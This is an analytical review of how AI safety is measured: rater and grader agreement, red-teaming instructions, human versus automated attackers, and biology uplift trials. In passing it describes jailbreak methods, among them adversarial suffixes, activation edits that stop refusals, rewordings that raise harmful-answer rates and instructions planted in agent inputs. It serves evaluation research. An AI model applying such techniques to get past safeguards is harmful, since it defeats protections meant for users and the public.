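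They also had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading hostility to foreigners, the probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. Testing only one wording per cell of a coverage table can therefore greatly understate the risk. Using all the rewordings, the team then forecast the worst query in 70% of the data from the other 30%, with good results. But the larger part was only a little over twice the size of the smaller, so this test was much easier than the ones Jones and colleagues used.

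The method requires access to the model's parameters, which outside testers seldom have, and it relies on an automated judge. If the judge misses a kind of harm, 10,000 samples won't reveal it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives another way to measure individual rare events directly, and suggests using the results in Jones and colleagues' forecasts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains agents so that their results on a few new tasks better predict their worst result across many. Such an agent would be easier to plan for, but its worst case could be just as bad.

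*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behavior from the model's answers alone. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a much longer one, and so on for four steps, the most extreme answers have a probability of one in 10,000, and testers don't have to find them by chance. The tested models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and as few as 200 queries were enough to estimate how often a model gave absurdly long answers. Such answers waste money and are easy to measure by counting words, but applying the method to harmful answers would require a judge that can rank degrees of harm.

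Eshra and colleagues generate their prompts with a mathematical recipe that turns random numbers into strings of words. This makes comparisons between models exact and repeatable, but no user writes like that, and they warn against reading the probabilities as rates in real use. OpenAI's deployment simulation uses conversations much closer to real ones, but it loses precision when a behaviour is rare enough.

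## Studies of judgement: how far reviewers and automated graders agree on harm

A failure rate depends on who decides which answers are failures. If one reviewer finds 30 harmful answers in a test and another finds 60, every estimate based on their verdicts will differ too. Researchers study this by giving the same answers to several people or programs and comparing the verdicts. This measures consistency but can't show that the verdicts are right, because reviewers who agree may share a mistake.

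### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two reviewers read 1,000 answers. Both flag the same 30 as harmful, each flags 20 that the other passes, and neither flags the remaining 930. They agree on 960 answers, or 96%, but most of that agreement is on plainly harmless answers. Each reviewer flags 5% of the answers. Two people who flagged 5% at random, without reading the answers, would both flag 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05) and both pass 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95), so they would agree on 90.5%.

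Cohen's kappa, a measure from 1960, counts only the agreement above that level:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The lower kappa figure describes this case better than 96% does, since the reviewers agreed on only 30 of the 70 answers that at least one of them flagged. Kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 are commonly called "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but these labels don't reflect how serious a mistake would be.

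Kappa also depends on the mix of answers. If half of the 1,000 had been harmful, the same 96% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.92. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two automated graders agreed on 95.2% of answers, with a kappa of 0.67. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a grader and two mental health experts agreed on 78% to 87% of cases, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

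Agreement also depends on what reviewers are asked to judge. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two people judged answers from six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Their kappa was 1.00 for every model in every language when judging whether the model had refused, but ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 when judging whether the answer was harmful.

### Eight graders on the same answers

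The choice of grader can change a test's result even when the answers stay the same. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, first reviewed 76 academic papers on red teaming. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the grading model, and 23 gave none. Only 13 used human annotation. Most of these papers therefore took their criterion for harm from a borrowed dataset, classifier or prompt. The search covered academic venues up to June 2025, so the counts may not describe practice inside AI companies.

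In the second part of the study, the team sent the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench to two small open models from Meta, Llama 2 and Llama 3, using two attacks. The first adds a computed string of characters to the request, and the second edits the model's internal calculations so that it stops refusing. Eight graders from the reviewed papers then judged the same 2,080 answers. The simplest searches for 37 phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any answer without one as a success. Three are classifiers, and four are grading prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4o. One person also labelled the 1,040 answers to the first attack and counted 48 as successes.

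| Grader | Kappa with human labels | Successes missed (of 48) | Extra successes counted | Attack success rate, Llama 2 | Attack success rate, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | – | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Refusal phrases | 0.69 | 7 | 27 | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.79 | 3 | 20 | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.65 | 21 | 6 | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.21 | 35 | 45 | 3.5% | 7.7% |
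| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5, no criteria | 0.65 | 16 | 16 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 0.76 | 10 | 12 | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o, scale of 0 to 10, with criteria | 0.71 | 7 | 24 | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 0.81 | 9 | 8 | 4.4% | 4.6% |

OpenAI Moderation matched the human labels on 92% of the 1,040 answers, but a program that labelled every answer a failure would have matched 95%. It found only 13 of the 48 successes, a sensitivity of 27%. All eight graders agreed that 918 answers were failures and ten were successes. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes.

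Two of the eight graders disagreed on which model was weaker. The attack worked more than twice as often on Llama 2 as on Llama 3 according to the HarmBench classifier, and more than twice as often on Llama 3 as on Llama 2 according to OpenAI Moderation. The human labels and the other six graders showed little difference between the models. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were answers to requests for misinformation such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the human labels did not count as successes. The phrase test classified 32 of those as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Only the difference between models found by OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A researcher who had used just one of these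 graders would have seen no sign of the problem.

The cutoff on a scale can also change the results. On the 1 to 5 scale, the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted and 1.3% when only a 5 counted, as in some of the reviewed papers. Kappa fell from 0.65 to 0.31 with the stricter cutoff. On the 0 to 10 scale, the rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cutoff tried, because GPT-4o put most of its scores at the two ends.

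The graders agreed on large differences. All of them rated editing the model as more effective than adding characters, by 58 to 91 percentage points. But changing the grader can reverse small differences, such as those between a model and its successor.

All 1,040 human labels came from the paper's first author, who also wrote the criterion after labelling 520 practice answers. The best grader's kappa of 0.81 measures agreement with one careful person, and nobody knows whether a second person would have agreed with the first as closely. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the labels as one reference point. The models and the judge are also old by late 2026, so the exact rates matter less than the reasons for the disagreements.

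### Doing what was asked and causing harm

A grader can judge whether the model did what the attacker wanted or whether the output could hurt anyone. Wan and colleagues call the first instruction compliance and the second harmful consequence. In their opening example, a model asked for fake news writes a joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it isn't true. A test that looks for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack because the model did not refuse, while a person may see no possible harm. A model that tries to explain how to make a bomb but gets the chemistry wrong has complied, though its instructions would not work.

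Their own criterion weighs the two questions differently depending on the severity of the request. For weapons, hacking or serious violence, an attack succeeds if the model agrees and gives steps towards the goal, even if those steps would fail. For fake news, defamation or insults, the text must plausibly cause harm, so obvious jokes don't count. One model agreed to give bomb-making instructions but supplied a recipe for sauce, which counts as a failed attack. The stricter treatment of severe requests seems sensible, since a reviewer can rarely test whether the steps work, and a model willing to try may do better after the next round of training.

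Some of the disagreements are plain errors. OpenAI Moderation checks the answer without the request and flags refusals because they mention bombs. The team also tried a toxic-language classifier but left it out of the comparison. The classifier flagged three of the 1,040 answers and none of the 48 successes, because dangerous instructions usually contain no toxic wording.

A test of compliance would not help in the warfarin case. The son's question is innocent and the model's answer is meant to help, so the answer can be harmful only through its consequences. Judging consequences requires knowledge of the subject. With some programming experience, the labeller in this study could have told whether a piece of code would run, but might have accepted an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

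Reviewers need a further category when they judge agents. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), reviewers judged agents that operate a phone, and they had a separate label for actions that were incomplete, malformed or aimed at the wrong target but not unsafe. With only "safe" and "unsafe" to choose from, they would have had to label an agent safe even when it avoided harm only because it was incapable.

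### Crowds, parents and specialists

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues' *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an early large study, found low agreement. In the study, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made nearly 39,000 attempts to get a model to say something bad, and three other people reviewed each attempt in a subset of 1,000. Agreement between the attacker and the reviewers on a five-point scale of success was 0.32 by Fleiss's kappa, which allows for more than two raters. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. The researchers doubted whether the crowdworkers had the expertise to evaluate some attacks, such as requests for instructions for making methamphetamine.

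Later studies looked at who the raters were. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the United States to each judge the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They removed 19 raters for careless work and kept 104, whose gender, age group and ethnicity were known. Groups differed in how far their members agreed with one another, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed most on a measure that corrects for chance agreement, while white raters agreed most when measured by the share who chose the most popular answer. Neither result shows that one group sees more harm than another. Some groups were also small, with only 13 multiracial raters.

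Still, the make-up of a panel can decide a label. If all 23 Black raters, 22% of the panel, had called a conversation unsafe and nobody else had, a majority vote would have labelled it safe.

Safety experts also labelled the DICES conversations, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of cases. Only the experts chose "unsafe" in 30% of cases, and only the crowd's majority did in 4%. The experts may have noticed dangers that the crowd missed, but some of the gap may also reflect their knowledge of company policy. They were in-house staff who write the guidelines for raters, and the questions covered matters such as political positions and product endorsements as well as physical harm.

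*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to early signs of danger to children, such as a request for a message that would draw a child away from trusted adults. Its raters varied by subject: a clinical psychologist judged answers about mental illness and emotional dependence, a child-safety practitioner helped calibrate the severity of grooming cases, and 30 parents judged most of the rest. When a second parent rated 30 of the prompts, the two parents agreed 78% of the time (kappa 0.53). When asked which of two answers was better, parents gave different verdicts in 29% of comparisons and picked opposite winners in 17.5%. Only one clinician rated the clinical categories, so there is no agreement figure for them, and clinicians might disagree just as often.

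Specialists disagree when several of them rate the same answers. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed answers on serious mental health situations and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. If half the answers were undesirable, that would be a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54, which is no better than the agreement among the parents.

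### Error and honest disagreement

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates the reasons why ratings vary. A rater may have misread the answer or stopped paying attention. Two raters may understand the criterion differently or disagree about what is acceptable. A rater who thinks "harmful" and "harmless" are both reasonable may have to pick one because the form allows only one choice. More careful rating reduces only the variation caused by misreading and inattention.

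It is hard to tell sincere beliefs from noise using the ratings alone. Aroyo and colleagues looked for carelessness in people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, but they say more work is needed to make the distinction. A speed check would miss inattentive raters who work slowly and might flag experienced raters who work fast.

The best evidence for real disagreement comes from Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, who also interviewed their raters. Three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes with a written guide, then rated 360 answers from four models on eight five-point scales without knowing which model wrote each answer. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the scales. Values below 0.40 count as poor, and a value of 1 would mean that all the variation in the scores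 came from differences between the answers.

The most lenient psychiatrist scored higher than the strictest in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%, whereas random error would have made these figures about equal. The widest gap was on whether an answer made the limits of an AI clear. In 163 of the 170 cases where the lenient psychiatrist gave a 4 on that scale, the strict one gave a 2. In the interviews, the strict psychiatrist said a high score required the model to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the model suggested professional help and didn't present its answer as therapy. A third considered warmth and practical next steps most important, because a person who finds an answer cold may close the chat and not try again.

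Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't remove these differences of principle, which is partly right. A rule requiring the model to state that it is an AI would have made the psychiatrists' scores on this scale agree almost completely, but they would still have disagreed about whether the rule was good.

The low reliability figures also somewhat overstate the disagreement. Like kappa, this measure falls when the answers differ little in quality, as answers from four capable models may. On suicidal thoughts, one of the most disputed subjects, scores were on average 0.60 points from their mean, compared with 0.46 for attention disorders, the least disputed. The paper is also inconsistent about its harm scales. According to the methods section, 5 is always the best score, but the results section presents the strict psychiatrist's high harm scores as a sign that this reviewer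 saw more danger. If the methods section is right, this psychiatrist considered the answers less dangerous than the others did.

### Rules, extra raters and adjudication

Improving the question is the cheapest remedy. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, when raters could choose "maybe" as well as yes or no, one rating per answer was as useful for choosing an automated grader as three ratings without that option. Collecting three ratings instead of one was the next best step. When a single rating decided whether to allow or block an answer, the result differed from the whole simulated population's decision in 30% of cases.

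Adding raters reduces error, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out, but it doesn't settle disagreements about values. If one psychiatrist gives a 4 and another a 2, the average is 3, a score neither thinks is right. More raters make the average steadier, but it still depends on the mix of strict and lenient raters the developer happened to recruit.

A developer can appoint someone to decide disputed cases. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, two reviewers judged each action separately, without seeing the model's name, the automated score or each other's verdict. They could mark a case as ambiguous, and a third expert decided the cases that needed adjudication. The researchers calculated agreement from the labels given beforehand. This order matters because adjudication leaves each case with a single label, which removes the disagreement from the data.

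An expert panel can also use a rule other than majority vote. For a grave harm, a developer might investigate every answer that even one specialist considers dangerous. In the warfarin case, the pharmacist's judgement would then have been enough to trigger an investigation, however many reviewers without medical training disagreed. This rule produces more false alarms, and a single very strict panel member could flag nearly everything.

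### Checking a grader against people

Anthropic advises researchers to compare automated graders with human experts, and several recent studies have done so. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two language models and three people judged 80 samples. Kappa for final answers averaged 0.74 between a model and a person and 0.68 between two people. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o with human annotators and found a kappa of 0.71 for harmful instructions but only 0.56 for ambiguous prompts.

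These samples often contain a far higher share of harmful answers than a real test would, which can hide how much a grader misses. For *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), people checked 76 answers that a grader had called unsafe and 76 that it had called safe. They changed about 11% of the first group to safe and 1.67% of the second to unsafe, and the paper describes the grader as conservative. But if the same grader flagged 50 answers in a test of 1,000, about 44 of the flags would be correct. At an error rate of 1.67%, the 950 answers it passed would include about 16 harmful ones, so it would have caught 44 of 60, or 73%. Even this estimate is uncertain, because 1.67% of 76 is about one answer. A developer who wants to know what a grader misses needs a much larger sample of the answers it passed.

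An automated grader's agreement with a person can also vary by language. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* compared its grader with a human annotator on 185 answers and found a kappa of 0.92 in English and 0.82 in Chinese. Both values are high, but the sample included extra unsafe answers and only one person labelled it.

A grader that agrees with people more than they agree with one another may still be a worse guide than their average rating. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports 488 ratings by 27 clinicians of how concerning a chatbot's replies were. Ratings of the same reply had a correlation of 0.41 between two clinicians and 0.49 between a clinician and the grader. Suppose that each clinician's rating combines a shared professional view with personal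 variation unrelated to anyone else's. One clinician's ratings would then have a correlation of √0.41, or 0.64, with the shared view, and a perfect grader would also reach 0.64 with a single clinician. The grader's own correlation with the shared view would be 0.49/0.64, or about 0.77. Under this assumption, the grader is a better guide to the shared view than one clinician, but a worse one than an average over several clinicians.

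In the same study, scores from two graders built on models from different companies had a correlation of 0.91. This figure is based on summary scores for whole conversations, so it isn't directly comparable with the clinicians' 0.41. Weilnhammer and colleagues take it as evidence that the choice of grader hardly matters. The correlation could also be high because the two models were trained on similar text and make similar errors, in which case a second grader would catch few of the errors made by the first.

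Automated graders don't always agree closely. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reported kappas of 0.47 to 0.66 between pairs of automated safety judges, although the judges' averages over many answers showed similar trends. Such graders may be good enough to track a large change in a model, but not to decide whether a particular answer is safe.

### Human labels as ground truth

Researchers who validate a grader usually treat the human label as the truth. This is reasonable for some questions. People agree almost perfectly on whether a model refused, and anyone can check whether code works by running it. The right dose of warfarin depends on a blood test, so a pharmacist's label can be right or wrong regardless of what other people think.

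For other questions, the label depends on whom the developer asks. In the DICES conversations, replacing the crowd's majority vote with the expert label raises the share of conversations labelled unsafe from 4% to 30%. The experts' labels are the right standard for applying the company's policy, because the experts write the guidelines, but the crowd's labels may be better for learning what users would find unacceptable.

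Harm is harder to judge in mental health, since nobody can look up the correct answer. Consequences may take months to appear, and the same reply may help one person and hurt another. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance, even though clinicians normally know far more about a patient than a single message reveals. A psychiatrist's label on a reply is an informed opinion, and a grader trained to match it will reproduce the psychiatrist's principles and any mistakes.

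Reviewers' opinions can still support a comparison between models if the same people judge both. OpenAI's clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, and moderate disagreement is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Smaller differences are less reliable. The psychiatrists in Jafari's study disagreed much more about how GPT-5 expressed its limits than about how Llama 3.2 did, so a stricter or more lenient panel could change the gap between the two models as well as their scores.

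## Controlled comparisons: instructions, human and automated testers, and trials with users

Two tests of the same model can give different results even if the reviewers agree perfectly, because the testers had different instructions, skills or tools. To find out how much one of these matters, researchers vary it and keep the rest the same. Ideally, they also assign testers to each version at random. If testers choose for themselves, the most skilled may favour one tool and make it look more effective than it is.

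### The effect of instructions

Ahmad and colleagues described how OpenAI gives some red teamers open instructions and others a specific threat, but they did not measure what difference this makes. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured this with AI testers in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and identified thirteen ways in which instructions differ. Some instructions did little more than ask testers to make the AI behave badly, while others named one area of risk and its subdivisions. They ranged from one line to more than 500 words. Some included complete worked attacks, and some never defined harm. Other differences were in the testers' expertise, the actions they had to avoid and the time they had, which ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

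For the experiment, the team took five sets of instructions that organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had written for human red teamers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. For bodily harm, the broadest version mentioned only physical harm, the middle one specified loss of life, and the most specific one referred to instructions for making a particular poison.

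An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each set and refined them by a fixed procedure. The team used them against five models with downloadable parameters, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Some of the models' responses were unusable, so another language model graded the remaining 20,812 results.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate | Source of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% | Set by the researchers |
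| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% | Measured after the rewriting |
| Without / with worked examples | 14.4% / 21.7% | Inherited from the original text |
| Without / with a definition of harm | 18.7% / 15.1% | Inherited from the original text |

Instructions with examples had a success rate about 1.5 times that of instructions without them. This is the largest difference in the table, but the evidence for it is weaker than the number of attacks suggests. Each original text had examples in either all its versions or none, and the averages imply that only about two of the five texts had them. Anything else those texts had in common, such as their tone or rules, could explain the result. The same problem affects definitions of harm. Long instructions had the highest raw average success rate, but short ones did best after adjustment for the other factors. The firmest finding about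 length is that medium instructions did worst.

The researchers did control how specific the instructions were, and this changed the overall success rate by only about two percentage points. The effect varied with the kind of harm. More detail lowered the success rate from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. Each kind of harm had only one very specific version, so these figures partly reflect which example the researchers picked. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, 13.9% of attacks based on the broad instruction about physical harm succeeded, but only 5.3% of those that named the poison did. A red team that asked only about the poison would have thought this model much safer than a red team that asked about physical harm in general.

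Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions had a modest effect on the odds of a successful attack, shifting them by a factor of about 1.24 on average. Changing the target model had a similar effect, with a factor of about 1.31. The four features in the table explained about 6% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded. Adding the target, the kind of harm and the original text to the analysis raised this to about 10%. The rest presumably depends on the individual prompts.

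A higher success rate also doesn't necessarily mean a better test. An attacker with a broad instruction can choose a mild harm that is easy to elicit, which the grader counts the same as a severe one. An attacker with examples can copy them and succeed often without finding anything new. Feffer and colleagues did not measure how many different faults each set of instructions exposed, which a developer would need to know to judge coverage.

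The testers were all AI models, so any conclusion about human red teamers is an inference. The team repeated the experiment with a stronger commercial model as the attacker and found the same main patterns, which suggests that the results are not specific to one small model. But some of the proposed explanations may apply only to language models. One is that a definition of harm may trigger refusals, and a person paid to attack a system is unlikely to react that way. People also get bored, remember what they tried yesterday and ask the organiser what an instruction means. Psychologists have found that the wording of a problem changes people's decisions and creative work, so instructions very probably affect human testers too, but the size and even the direction of the effect could differ. Feffer and colleagues present their simulations as a reason to run such studies with people.

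A published attack success rate is hard to interpret without the instructions given to testers, because readers can't tell which harms the testers were looking for. If publishing the exact text would help attackers, a developer can still describe its length, subject, examples and definitions.

### People and programs on the same targets

Crucible is a website where people practise attacking language models. Each challenge sets a goal, such as getting a model to reveal a secret. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made at 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Success rates were higher with automation on 25 of the 30 challenges.

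The users chose their own methods, so the gap of 22 percentage points doesn't show how much automation would help an average tester. People who can write an attack program probably already know more about the subject. Automated sessions also averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 in manual ones. This difference is partly due to how the researchers defined the categories, since they labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. The effects of persistence and automation are therefore hard to separate in these data.

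Manual solutions were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones. (The paper says they were 5.2 times as fast, but its medians give a ratio of nearly eight.) Mulla and colleagues point out that people have little reason to write a program for a challenge they can solve in two minutes, so the slower times for automation partly reflect harder challenges. They recommend that people devise the strategy and programs carry it out, but their figures give this idea little support. Users who mixed the two methods solved 63.1% of their challenges, while those who used only automation solved 76.9%. The mixed group may have turned to programs only after failing by hand, in which case they were using them on the challenges they found hardest.

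In a few challenges, only one method worked. Thirty-three people tried the deeptweak challenge. About 16 of them used automation, and nine of those succeeded, while nobody succeeded by hand. In the squeeze3 challenge, seven people succeeded by hand and none by automation, but only about two had tried to automate it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a better-matched comparison, in which people and an automated search attacked AI agents in the same 29 scenarios. Most of the agents had added defences, and the attackers tried to make the agents follow instructions planted in the material they were reading. The people were contestants in a competition with a first prize of $8,000, and at least one of them succeeded in every scenario. The automated search, with up to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded in 69% of the scenarios and failed in the other nine.

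That result compares a crowd, usually several hundred people at most per scenario, with a single run of the automated search. The search's results varied so much between runs that repeated tries would probably have helped it. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two people. On this evidence, an automated attacker in 2025 was about as good as a committed individual and clearly worse than a large group. The contestants also spent unequal effort on different scenarios, which makes the individual scores less reliable.

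Attack programs have improved since then. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one from OpenAI that tests its drafts on a target model and revises them before submitting an attack. The paper also plots success against the number of queries to the target, which is more informative than a single success rate when a program can make thousands of attempts in the time a person makes ten. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) still describes manual red teaming as critical for finding new kinds of attack, and warns that automated methods make red teaming harder to distinguish from running a benchmark.

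Success rates don't measure how varied the findings are. *Beyond Automation* (2026) counts distinct findings, but in ordinary software. It compares two groups of human penetration testers, who look for security flaws by trying to break in. One group could use a language model, and the other worked without one. Testers with the model reported an average of 15.3 findings each, compared with 5.6 for those without it. Collectively, the group with the model found 104 distinct flaws, and the other group found 62.

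Both groups found 46 of these flaws. The testers with a model found 58 that the others missed, and the testers without one found 16 that the first group missed, including ten of high severity and one critical. A company that relied only on model-assisted testers would have found 104 flaws, compared with 62 for unassisted testers, but would still have missed 11 serious ones. Some of the 16 may be due to chance, since two groups working in the same way would also produce different lists. To separate chance from a real human advantage, the researchers would need a second group under each condition. The overlap formula used for two red teams gives an estimated total of 104 × 62 / 46, or about 140 flaws. Together the groups found 120, so about 20 would remain, and probably more if both tended to miss the same difficult ones.

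### Who the testers are

Developers often try to recruit red teamers with varied backgrounds, on the theory that people notice harms that affect them. Google DeepMind tested this in *STAR* (2024), a method for human red teaming. When an attack aimed to elicit harmful content about a particular demographic group, members of that group made half of the attempts and outsiders made the rest. Two reviewers labelled the results, and an arbitrator handled disagreements. The project also matched reviewers to the material by expertise or background.

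The outsiders are valuable in this design because they serve as a comparison group. Suppose a developer hires Muslim testers to look for anti-Muslim answers and they find 40. Without a comparison group, the developer can't tell whether other testers would have found the same 40. The comparison also requires similar reviewers for both groups' attacks. If group members judge one set and outsiders judge the other, a higher success rate could come from better attacks or from stricter labels. A developer would hire different red teamers in the first case and different reviewers in the second.

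For many faults, skill probably matters more than background. In the penetration-testing study, the median score without a language model was 13, but one person in that group scored 158, higher than anyone who had the model. On Crucible, 41.1% of users solved no challenges, while others solved many. *The Attacker Moves Second* warns that an average over all contestants can make human attackers look weak, because beginners and people submitting spam lower it. The number of red teamers in a system card is therefore a poor guide to how hard they tested the model, since ten people chosen for their past results could easily test it harder than 200 volunteers.

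Subject knowledge is another kind of skill, and finding the problem in the warfarin case depended on it. A red teamer without medical training might have seen the same answer and not flagged it, because it advised the son to ring a doctor. A controlled study of the effect of subject knowledge would give specialists and non-specialists the same model, time and instructions, and have a separate panel judge both groups' findings.

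### Trials with and without a model

A red teamer who gets a dangerous answer has shown that the model will give it, but not whether the answer enables anyone to do something new. Researchers study this by giving one group of people a model and another group only the internet. They call the difference in results uplift, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as a change in human capability or performance that is attributable to AI access. With a control group, researchers can measure how long the work takes without the model, which participants and graders in Anthropic's biology exercise with Mythos 5.2 had to guess.

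Biology is the main subject of such trials because models do well on written tests of it. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. An organiser of a later trial, writing for METR (2026), explains that it was still unclear whether novices could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without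 the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. In 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* was completing all three core tasks, which the organisers call their most demanding measure. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three, so two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

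The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak and does not prove that the models gave no help.

Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded in growing and maintaining human cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Across the four later tasks, a larger share of the model group reached 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results for all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval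 from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests modest help, and a fourfold increase is unlikely.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without models on three of the four sets that had expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison doesn't show that the novices had become better biologists. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

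The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from both trials that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It also cites two earlier studies of written tasks, which used much older models and found little effect. One was OpenAI's test of GPT-4 with 100 participants, and the other was an exercise by the research institute RAND in which teams planned attacks. The review adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. A trial of novices could miss this group, which may also be more dangerous.

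One explanation for the weak laboratory result is that such work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by doing something with their hands. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause in the transcripts and laboratory notebooks. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, a computational problem that needs no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the correct pieces, but only 12 of them finished the task, so most appeared to have failed at the bench.

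Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people used and found that only 29 had both the right pieces and the right method. Counting only those 29, the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). The 29 may have been more able to begin with, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice. Still, the models frequently gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Repeating the trial with current models might show more uplift, even if the participants were equally inexperienced.

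### Danger ratings and actual help

Uplift is a difference between two success rates:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

For the core tasks in the laboratory trial, the difference was 5.2% − 6.6%, or −1.4 percentage points. For cell culture, it was 68.8% − 55.3%, or +13.5 points. A reviewer who rates an answer as dangerous doesn't observe either rate. The reviewer judges whether the text contains something that could contribute to harm, and the text would be the same even if every participant already had that information from a textbook.

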